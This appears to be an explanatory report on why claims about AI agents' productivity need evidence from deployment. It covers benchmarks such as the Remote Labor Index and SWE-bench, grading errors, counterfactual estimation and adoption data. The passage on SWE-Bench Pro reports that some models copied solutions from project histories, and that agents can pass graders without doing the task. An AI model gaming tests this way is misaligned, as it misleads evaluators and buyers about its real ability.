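# Why claims about the productivity and organisational value of AI agents need evidence from deployment

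## What a productivity claim about an AI agent asserts

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to complete a task in several steps. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, research questions and operate other programs. Before buying an agent, a manager will usually see test scores, which give the percentage of a set of tasks it completed. The manager wants to know what the agent will add in their own organisation, with its particular staff, systems and customers. Productivity means output of a stated quality per unit of input, such as an hour of labour, and a test score doesn't measure most of what determines that ratio.

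An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and rules for retrying or stopping. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as one model paired with one harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. The harness can affect results considerably. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a coding test of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is one task against six, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The paper also cites a test of reproducing research results on which an older model, GPT-4o, solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for the purpose and 6.7% in a general one. A buyer who puts a high-scoring model into a different harness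 is therefore using a different agent from the one that was tested.

This report uses two kinds of evidence throughout. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, run outside any organisation's daily work. A deployment study, or field study, follows real workers or customers who use an agent for work they would have done anyway.

### Three claims in one sentence

"This agent handles refunds" can mean that the agent is able to complete the task. A well-built benchmark tests this capability claim directly. In Anthropic's guide, success depends on the final state of the environment. For example, an agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

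The sentence can also mean that the agent completes the task without using too much time, computing or human supervision. Gertler and colleagues compared two runs of the same model with the same prompt. As a single agent, it worked for 20 minutes, cost $9 and produced a broken computer game. In a fuller harness with several agents, it worked for 6 hours, cost $200 and produced a game that ran. The second run shows that the task can be done, but whether $200 is acceptable depends on what a working game is worth to the buyer and what a developer would have charged for it.

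A productivity claim can also mean that the organisation is better off. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) also treats this as a separate level of evaluation. Organisational value is the gain that remains after the organisation has paid for the agent, its supervision, its errors and the changes it requires. An agent can be capable and cheap and still add no value, for instance if nobody reads the reports it writes. An agent with a mediocre score can still be valuable if its mistakes are easy to spot and its successes save hours of tedious work.

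### With the agent and without it

To call an organisation better off with an agent is to compare two states of that organisation. Let Y be a result it cares about, say the number of customer problems it resolves in a month on a given budget. Write Y(1) for the result with the agent, and Y(0) for the result in the same place and the same month without it. The claim is then about the difference:

effect of the agent = Y(1) − Y(0)

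Only one of the two states happens, so an organisation that adopts the agent sees Y(1) and has to estimate Y(0), the counterfactual. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) gives an example from contact centres, the teams that handle customers' calls. A centre that moves staff to the evening shift can measure how long callers then wait, but not how long the same callers would have waited under the old roster. The difference between Y(1) and Y(0) can also be zero or negative, although researchers often call it "uplift". That word suggests improvement, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

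The Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its staff union publicly disagreed about this subtraction in 2025. In July the bank announced that it would replace 45 customer-service jobs with an AI voice bot. According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, staff reported rising workloads despite claims that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union told the Australian technology publication Information Age that call numbers were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

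Both accounts of the calls could be true. If weekly calls would have risen by 3,000 without the bot (an invented figure) and the bot removes 2,000, staff still get 1,000 more than before. The bank's number would be the difference between Y(1) and Y(0), and the union's would be the change since last month. Neither is a measure of the staff hours still needed, which the decision about the 45 jobs depended on. Siddiqui and Perera allow for the difference between calls and hours in their simulations, where a call that the bot fails to resolve takes staff up to 90 seconds longer than it otherwise would.

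Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate a system's effect. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) gives an illustration in which results were already improving before a system went live. A simple comparison of averages counts that ongoing improvement as an effect of the system. If the analyst instead extends the earlier trend past the launch date and compares results with it, the estimated effect is negative. The extended trend is still a guess at Y(0), but a better one than assuming that nothing else would have changed.

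A benchmark measures neither state. It has no customers whose calls go up or down and no colleague who picks up a half-finished job. Siddiqui and Perera's benchmark comes closest to an exception, because it replays the same simulated calls under different plans and so simulates both states. They write that how well the result describes a real call centre depends on the simulator's assumptions. They also asked ten language models to forecast the effects of changes to these simulated centres. On average, the models got the direction of each effect right but overstated the size of several. For example, their forecasts of the extra repeat calls that follow when an AI voice agent takes over some of the answering were about five times too high.

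### Speed and value

A comparison of work before and after an agent arrives can measure either speed, which is how much faster a given task goes, or value, which is how much more useful work results. The two would match if people kept doing the same tasks, but people do more of the tasks that now take less time or effort.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, works through a small case in a note on task substitution. An engineer has an eight-hour day and spends it on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change and does nothing for documents. The engineer keeps splitting the day evenly and now produces four documents and eight code changes. There are two ways to compute the gain in speed:

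- On the old tasks, work that took 8 hours now takes 6, a gain of 33%.
- On the new tasks, the 8 hours of work would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value lies between the two. The speedup on old tasks understates it by ignoring the benefit of shifting effort towards what AI does well. The speedup on new tasks is too high because it counts each extra code change as worth an hour, although the engineer did not think it worth an hour before. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, the formula METR uses for its graphs, it rises by about 41%. The range widens quickly as AI gets faster. When a code change falls from five hours to one, METR's figures are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. METR notes that it could reverse where they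 misjudge.

The gap is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which a person does only because AI has made them quick. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, METR's Cunningham (2026) compares the effect to selling a Cadillac at the price of a Toyota. A buyer who would never have paid full price for the Cadillac gains something, but less than the difference between the two prices. Cunningham's example is a person who spends five minutes a day on AI-assisted literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. Measured by speed, this looks like sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day, but its value depends on how much anyone needed the reviews.

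There is some evidence that people shift their work in this way. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with its model Claude would not have happened otherwise. This work included nice-to-have data dashboards, but also documentation, testing and small repairs that may prove useful later, so it would be wrong to count it all as worthless. In a trial that METR (2026) described in February, developers said they attempted different types of task with agents, and METR warned that the time differences it measured might not correspond to differences in value. In a later METR survey of technical workers, the median reported gain in speed was larger than the reported gains in value.

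How far a speed-up on some tasks raises total output depends on how the tasks fit together. Suppose AI makes a worker β times as fast on tasks that fill a share s of the working day. If the job needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, Cunningham shows, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/β)

If an AI agent makes a worker five times faster at tasks that take up 10% of the day, the gain in output depends on whether one task can replace another. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the slow ones limit the gain to 8.7%. If any task can replace any other, the worker can spend the whole day on the fast ones, and output rises by 400%. In an intermediate case, where people keep dividing their time as they did before, the gain is 17.5%. The gain also depends on when the 10% was measured. If it is the share of the day after adoption, the fixed-proportions gain is 40% instead of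 8.7%, because those tasks used to take up far more of the day. A benchmark could establish the fivefold speed-up exactly without showing which of these gains to expect.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the steps combine. An organisation has 100 staff who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. Half of them use an agent, for tasks that fill 30% of their time, or 600 hours. The agent saves 40% of those 600 hours, which frees 240 hours, or 6% of the organisation's total.

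Checking the agent's output and redoing what it got wrong use up a third of the time saved, which leaves 160 hours a week, or 4%. Half of those hours go to useful work, and the rest go to waiting for other people, low-priority tasks and slack. The organisation therefore gains 80 hours of useful work a week, or 2%, which is roughly the time of two full-time employees. It still has to subtract the cost of the agent from the value of those hours.

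A seller could say that the agent saves 40% of the time on a task while the finance department reports a saving of 2%, and both could be telling the truth. In the table, one factor changes at a time and the others stay at their starting values.

| Factor | Start | Change | Result (start: 2%) | What a benchmark contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the agent | 50% | 80% | 3.2% | Nothing direct |
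| Share of their time on suitable tasks | 30% | 15% | 1% | Which tasks the agent can do, but not how much of the week they fill |
| Time saved on those tasks | 40% | 60% | 3% | Whether the agent completes similar tasks, and how long it runs |
| Saving lost to checking and rework | One third | Two thirds | 1% | Error rates on the test tasks |
| Remaining time that goes to useful work | Half | A quarter | 1% | Nothing direct |

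If a new model finished the suitable tasks instantly, the time saved on them would rise from 40% to 100%. With everything else unchanged, the result would be 5%. If the model's work also needed no checking, the result would be 7.5%. To exceed 7.5%, the organisation would have to bring in more users, find more work that suits the agent or make better use of the freed time.

In practice the factors affect one another. A more reliable agent needs less checking and will probably attract more users, while the staff who adopt it last may have the least suitable work. Checking can also take more time than the agent saves. Some of Anthropic's engineers reported spending more time on tasks with Claude, partly because they had to debug and clean up its code. The arithmetic includes only hours, not better quality or valuable work that nobody could have attempted before, so such an organisation might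 gain more than 2%.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a representative sample of working-age Americans each quarter about generative AI at work. The FRED Blog plots three of their series: the share of workers who used it in the past week, the share of work hours in which it assisted, and the time it saved. These roughly match the early steps of the example. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the reported saving was 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier. That figure corresponds to the 6% in the example, or perhaps to the 4% if respondents subtracted their checking time. It covers chatbots as well as agents, relies on people's own estimates, and does not measure what they did with the time saved.

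### Evidence from one workplace

Most of the factors in the table are facts about a workplace, so finding them requires studying one. A deployment study can do this and, with a suitable comparison group, can also estimate Y(0). Its result is specific to the staff, tasks, agent and period studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as "informative about a specific configuration". It proposes that a sound claim name the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the alternative and the period, and add that any broader claim needs more evidence.

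Buyers will find a productivity result hard to apply, because their workplace is almost never the one studied. A bank that gained 2% from an agent may have had twice as many willing users as the next bank, or half as much checking to do. Anyone can rerun a benchmark anywhere, but it doesn't measure how a workplace performs with or without the agent, which is the comparison a buyer wants. The studies that come closest to making that comparison were done in particular workplaces, and their results may not hold in others.

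## What a benchmark score establishes

The Remote Labor Index is probably the benchmark closest to paid work. It has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent tested completed 2.5% of the projects at least as well as the professional had. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

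How the researchers built the test determines what a manager can conclude from the 41.3%. At each step they had to hold constant something that varies in a workplace, because scores are comparable only if every agent faces the same task.

### Building and running a work benchmark

A benchmark's builders first choose its tasks. Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped those they could not test in a standard way. They excluded physical work and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded jobs that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. Every project in the final 23 categories has a clear end and a result that someone can judge on delivery. Much of what people do in an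 organisation has neither, and the benchmark does not measure how much.

Taking tasks from real life doesn't by itself make a test realistic. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) rated 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of how people and AI systems work together, such as clarifying a vague request. Chatbot Arena earned at least partial credit on four aspects. Arena-Hard, which takes its questions from Chatbot Arena but scores them differently, earned partial credit on one. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools and talk to a user while following a set of policies, got full marks for workflow realism. Most of the 16 benchmarks test conversation or knowledge, so the number with full marks can't be generalised to benchmarks of paid work, but the Arena example applies to any test that researchers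 build from part of a larger record.

In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did each job also supplied its brief, and the researchers went back to that person when something was unclear or missing. One brief is for a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and specifies a 3D model and images in rose and yellow gold. Another is for an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds, set to a voice-over that the client provides. Requests inside an organisation are often vaguer, such as "could you sort out the onboarding documents?" Someone then has to find out which documents are meant, who they are for, and whether the head of department has already promised something else, and the priority may change in the meantime.

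The agent also receives a folder of input files, which together with the brief contain enough information to finish the project. A benchmark score therefore doesn't measure whether the agent can find that information. Employees usually have to search for it in old emails and in systems they need permission to use, or ask the colleague who handled the matter last year.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the conditions for its mid-2026 tests. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor if the task needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The conditions were deliberately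 generous because the aim was to measure what the models can do. But the agent could not ask the real client anything, and nobody changed the assignment halfway through.

Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as the commissioned work. In the first round of tests, a judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, and the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Every failure counts the same, whether a file won't open or a floor plan contains one wrong measurement, although a client would notice the first problem within a minute and may not notice the second until building work starts.

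### Hours, prices and scores

The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5. The average price was about $633 and the median was $200, so a few large commissions pull the averages up. The rate counts each project equally, whatever its price. Manus, the agent that scored 2.5% in 2025, completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value.

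Scores rose slowly at first. The best published result was 4.2% when the Center for AI Safety tested three newer models and found 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Within months, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Part of the rise to 15.8% came from better harnesses and, according to the Center, from the reviewing agent, which turned extra spending into better work. The scores therefore reflect whole systems and their budgets, which is what a buyer would want, but they are a weaker measure of the models alone.

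*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, instead of from a marketplace. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the work on which the tasks are based, and 220 of the tasks are public. In October 2025 the paper reported that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, and that performance was improving roughly linearly over time. Models have advanced a good deal since then, so that result is best read as a minimum for current models.

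In the same month, the best models were close to experts on GDPval and failed 97.5% of the projects in Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. They describe GDPval's tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, whereas their own projects take people more than twice as long as those in earlier benchmarks and often require drawing, video or 3D modelling. Both results can be right, but neither benchmark has the same mix of tasks as a given company's work.

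Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. That is a sensible choice for tracking frontier models, but it makes the benchmark less representative of ordinary office work.

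### If the agent delivers the whole project

There is a good argument that the limits described so far matter less as scores rise. If an agent can take a client's brief and return finished work that the client would have paid for, an organisation has little left to add. Suppose a firm would have paid a freelancer $200 for a logo and gets an equally good one from an agent for $20. The firm has to write a brief and look at the result either way, and the freelancer's price is a fair estimate of what it would otherwise have spent, so it doesn't need a field study to establish that it gained about $180.

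This argument is largely right for self-contained work that an organisation buys by the piece. It holds best when the buyer often orders the same kind of thing and can easily tell good work from bad. The few successes in the 2025 tests were mostly of this sort: sound effects, advertisements and logos, short reports, and code for interactive charts. With an automation rate of 41.3%, the argument now covers far more work than it did a year ago.

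Even here, though, the buyer has to find out which projects the agent has completed. One of the index's own measures, "autoflation", leaves this cost out. It is the percentage by which the bill for all the projects falls when each is done by the cheapest method that succeeds:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the professionals' prices)

In an invented example, professionals charge $200 for each of ten projects, and an agent costs $20 per attempt and completes four of them. Under the formula, the bill falls from $2,000 to $1,280, a saving of 36%, because the formula omits the cost of the six failed attempts. A buyer who tries the agent on all ten projects and then hires professionals for the six failures pays $1,400, a saving of 30%. If checking each result costs $10, the saving is 25%.

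Trying the agent first pays off when

p × V > c + k

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V the professional's price, c the cost of an attempt and k the cost of checking the result. For Claude Fable 5, p was 0.158. At the average price of $633, p × V comes to $100, which is less than the $150 that an attempt was allowed to cost. At 41.3% it comes to $261, so under the same cap an average project would be worth trying, but a median one at $200 would not. Actual spending was often below the cap, and the calculation assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects, which was not true of Manus. It still shows why a buyer needs the price of an attempt as well as the success rate.

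Buyers could avoid much of this cost if they could predict which jobs agents would fail, but the length of a job is little help. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as jobs took professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some artwork and code that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

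Checking the work can also require the skill the buyer hoped not to pay for. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

The argument is much weaker for work that employees do inside an organisation. There, working out the brief may be the hard part, and employees are expected to answer questions about their analysis months later. Mazeika and colleagues note that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research organisation Epoch AI's standard for employees when tested on the organisation's regular tasks.

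Piecework also changes, so an agent could master the index's 240 projects while clients increasingly order other kinds of work. Most of the projects with a known date come from the past five years, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is already shifting and that clients ask for new combinations of skills.

### Errors in scoring

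Benchmark scores can overstate an agent's performance because many benchmarks use automatic graders, which can accept work that a professional would reject.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a change to the code, and the grader runs tests on it. In the actual projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared these two standards on 18 tasks from two large projects. The agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but nobody could easily have used as it stood, because its tests, formatting or general quality fell short. The study was small, and METR itself judged one attempt per task.

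For a larger review, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests, without being told who had written them. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50% of the human standard. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged about half of the changes that had passed the tests. On average, the automatic scores were 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, or 35 points higher without the adjustment.

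Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or did not solve the problem. Each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and today's agents may well do better. Maintainers also rejected 32% of the code that the projects had already merged, which suggests that part of their standard is personal taste.

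According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, the AI company Cognition published a benchmark in June 2026 meant to score whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. The best model reached 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest part.

Graders can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests accounted for much of the models' apparent remaining weakness. OpenAI advised developers to move to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

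SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and experienced software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions omit, and some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour, so correct work fails. Other tests check too little, so incomplete work passes.

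A grader examines what the agent hands in, and an agent can sometimes produce a result that looks right without doing the task. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks, because the sound ones make up only 70%. Incomplete solutions that the tests let through could explain some of these passes. Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes.

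OpenAI attributes many of the broken tasks to how they were sourced. Maintainers and contributors wrote the original problem reports and code for each other, often over a long exchange. When a benchmark builder takes a task out of that exchange, the instructions and the tests may no longer match. Removing the colleagues therefore made the benchmark less accurate as well as less realistic.

Human judges avoid some of these errors, but they are expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human judges. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 8.3%. According to the Center, this is because judging a project requires opening the files in professional software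 and using that software well, which is also where the agents doing the work are weakest.

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark score covers only what the benchmark's builders chose to measure. A review of 84 papers on AI agents from 2023 to 2025 found that 83% used technical measures such as accuracy, while 30% used economic ones. Only 15% combined technical measures with human-centred ones. The review appeared before GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which both base their tasks on paid work, so the share using economic measures may have grown. None of the 16 benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues coded scores whether an agent's output helps the user verify it.

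### What managers can use scores for

A score is most useful for comparing systems that have done the same tasks under the same conditions. Such comparisons work even with a flawed grader, as long as its errors affect the systems in similar ways. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge badly overrated the newest models, but it ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

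Model rankings can change with the tasks and the scoring rules. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model first out of 74, with 65 points against a median of 40 for comparable models. In the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx. The earlier Claude Fable 5 refused to answer some questions because of safety restrictions. As *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains, it ranked at or near the top when testers let an older model answer in its place, and considerably lower when they counted refusals as failures. The second ranking is more relevant to a buyer whose work would trigger such refusals. Artificial Analysis also publishes cost and time per task. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting is among the most expensive and slowest models, at $26.54 and 44 minutes.

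A low benchmark score can be enough reason for an organisation to skip a trial. An agent that fails nearly every commissioned project when given a complete brief, all the files and a day to work is unlikely to manage similar projects alone from a vague brief. A high score is much weaker evidence of how an agent will perform at work, because the workplace may lack the conditions that made the score possible. Before ruling an agent out, a buyer should check that the tests were sound and the harness adequate. An agent that fails alone may still help a person who can correct it. A judgement based on low scores also goes out of date quickly. In October 2025, it would have ruled out every agent on the Remote Labor Index.

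Benchmarks are also the fastest way to follow this kind of change. With three judges per project and 11.4 minutes per judgement, people need about 137 hours to score a new agent on all 240 projects, and they can then compare it with earlier agents immediately. It is harder to tell how much usefulness rises with the score. In METR's review, the share of code that maintainers would merge grew more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by about 10 percentage points a year. This estimate is uncertain. When METR includes only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error.

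## Who uses an agent, and how they use it

An agent attempts every task in a benchmark, but employees in an organisation decide which tasks to give it, and many give it none. Their choices determine how many of the staff use the agent and for how much of their time, which are the first two factors in the earlier worked example.

### From access to regular use

An employee needs access to the agent, then has to try it, keep using it, and use it for work that matters to the organisation. They can give it up at any point. In an invented organisation with 1,000 employees, 800 are given access and 480 try the agent. Three months later, 240 still use it. Of these, 180 use it for small things such as tidying up emails and save half an hour a week each. The other 60 use it for a main part of their job and save five hours a week each.

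Together, the 800 people with access save 390 hours a week, or about 23 minutes per employee across all 1,000 employees. If the organisation gives access to the remaining 200 and they use the agent as the first 800 do, the average rises to 29 minutes. If it instead adds no licences but helps another 60 existing users apply the agent to a main part of their job, the average rises to 40 minutes.

Leaving out the people who gave up also changes what a survey finds. A survey of current users reaches the 240 who stayed, and they save an average of 1.6 hours a week. Across everyone who tried the agent, the average is half that. Giving up can be sensible, for example when someone finds that the agent gets their spreadsheets wrong and goes back to doing them by hand.

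In a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). About three in ten of these users therefore use AI daily, and the 53% includes people who open a chatbot only every few months. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so the share who use agents can't be larger and is probably much smaller.

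Use can vary as much within a company as between companies. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports interviews with staff in eleven teams of one software company. In the ten teams with comparable questionnaires, the share of interviewees who rated their use at 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 ranged from one in five to five in seven. The exact range means little, because the groups were tiny and included only people willing to talk. In a group of five, one person's answer moves the result by 20 percentage points. Verì also warns against treating frequency of use as a measure of value, because someone who seldom uses AI may use it for something important.

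### Offering an agent and using one

An organisation can choose who gets access, but unless it makes the agent compulsory, it can't choose who uses it. A study that gives access to some workers at random therefore measures the effect of the offer. This is smaller than the effect on the people who take it up:

effect of the offer = share who use the agent because of the offer × effect on those users

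Suppose a company has 200 support workers and offers an agent to 100 of them, picked at random. Sixty of them use it, and so do ten of the other 100, through private accounts. The workers who were offered the agent resolve an average of 52 cases a week, and the others average 50, so the effect of the offer is two cases per worker per week.

About 10% of the first group would presumably have used an agent without the offer, as 10% of the second group did. Another 40% ignore the offer, which leaves 50% who use an agent because of it. The offer changes agent use only for that 50%, so the difference of two cases per person between the groups must come from them. Their average gain is 2 ÷ 0.5, or four cases each.

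Comparing users with non-users within the first group would be simpler, but it would give a different answer. If the 60 users resolve an average of 54 cases and the 40 non-users resolve 49, the agent may not account for the whole difference of five, because the people who took up the offer may have been quicker to begin with.

The formula assumes that chance decides who gets the offer and that the offer affects results only through use of the agent. A training session that comes with the agent can break the second assumption. If the session alone adds half a case for everyone who receives the offer, the agent's effect on those users is three cases instead of four. Agent users can also break it by clearing all the easy cases and leaving the hard ones to colleagues, because the group without the offer then performs worse than it would in an office with no agents.

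The offer must also not discourage anyone from using an agent, as it might if an employee dropped a private tool because the official one came with monitoring. Finally, enough people must use the agent because of the offer. If only 5% do, a chance difference of half a case between the groups becomes an error of ten cases in the estimated effect on users.

A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs to know the effect of offering the agent, since licences for people who ignore it also cost money. The effect on users is more useful for forecasting another team's gains. If only 20% of that team would use the agent because of the offer, and they gained as much as the users in the study, the team would gain an average of 0.8 cases per person.

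The figure of four cases applies only to people who were persuaded by an offer to use the agent. The 40 who ignored the offer may have done so because the agent didn't suit their work. A manager who then makes the agent compulsory requires these people to use it too, and should expect fewer than four cases from them.

### Usage records

Organisations can follow adoption through telemetry, the records that software keeps of its own use. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to identify stages of adoption from these records. Its starting point is that an agent can "pass every benchmark and be abandoned by its intended users". Software for monitoring live agents records the resulting fall in use, but not the reason for it.

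The usual dashboards count activity. Microsoft's, for example, counts a person as an active user of its Copilot assistant if they took at least one intentional action with it in the past 28 days. An employee who asked for one summary this month counts the same as one whose whole job has changed. Microsoft also has a finer scale, which defines a habitual user as someone who used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Young objects that this still measures only how often people use the tool, so a manager can't learn from it what is holding the others back.

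Young's framework has five stages: Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed. It assigns a team to a stage when the team's recorded behaviour crosses set thresholds, and it has a matching response for each kind of stall. A team that tried the agent once and stopped presumably needs different help from one that uses it every day for trivial tasks. The framework classifies only groups because, Young argues, scoring individuals would amount to surveillance and damage the trust on which honest usage data depends.

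So far, the evidence for the framework comes from simulations. Young's software could tell a healthy group from five kinds of failed adoption in artificial populations where the right answer was known, which shows that a computer can work out the stages from usage records. Young acknowledges that it is unknown whether the thresholds match real workplaces, so a manager can use the stages as a list of questions but should treat the thresholds as guesses.

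Young bases the argument that shallow use is the main problem on figures from ActivTrak, a workforce-monitoring software company. ActivTrak tracked more than 120,000 workers and found that 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% made it a consistent part of their work. In another ActivTrak analysis, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week.

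Spending little time in a tool is a fair sign of shallow use for chatbots but a poor one for agents, because an employee can spend two minutes writing an instruction and leave the agent to work for three hours. Long hours are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it. This could mean that programmers have rebuilt their work around it or that they spend a lot of time supervising it, and probably means both.

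### What people delegate and how much they check

People don't give an agent a random sample of their work. Anthropic estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which Claude's success rate fell to 50%. For tasks sent through its API, the interface that other software uses to call the model, this length was about 3.5 hours, nearly twice what METR had found with a fixed set of tasks. For tasks on the Claude website, it was about 19 hours.

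Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. Users can split a complex task into steps and correct the model along the way, which is a real advantage of working with a person. They also bring tasks that they expect to succeed. This second reason is a selection effect, meaning that the result is distorted because the tasks studied differ from those the claim is about. If a company's staff report that the agent nearly always succeeds, the company learns that they choose its tasks well, but much less about how the agent would do on the tasks they keep for themselves, which may be most of the work.

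People often share a task with the model instead of handing it over. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that joint work made up 52% of use on the Claude website, down from 57% a year earlier. In the August 2025 survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that they used Claude in about 60% of their work. They could fully delegate only up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. They were still directing or checking most of the work they did with Claude. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 20% is probably out of date.

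How carefully they check can matter as much as how good the agent is. Suppose an agent drafts 100 replies to customers and 90 are right. Writing a reply by hand takes ten minutes and checking a draft takes two. The three workers in this invented example use the same agent:

| Worker | What they do | Minutes spent | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Sends every draft unread | 0 | 10 |
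| Careful | Checks all drafts, rewrites 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 5 correct ones | 330 | 2 |
| Suspicious | Checks all drafts, rewrites all 10 wrong ones and 50 correct ones | 800 | 0 |

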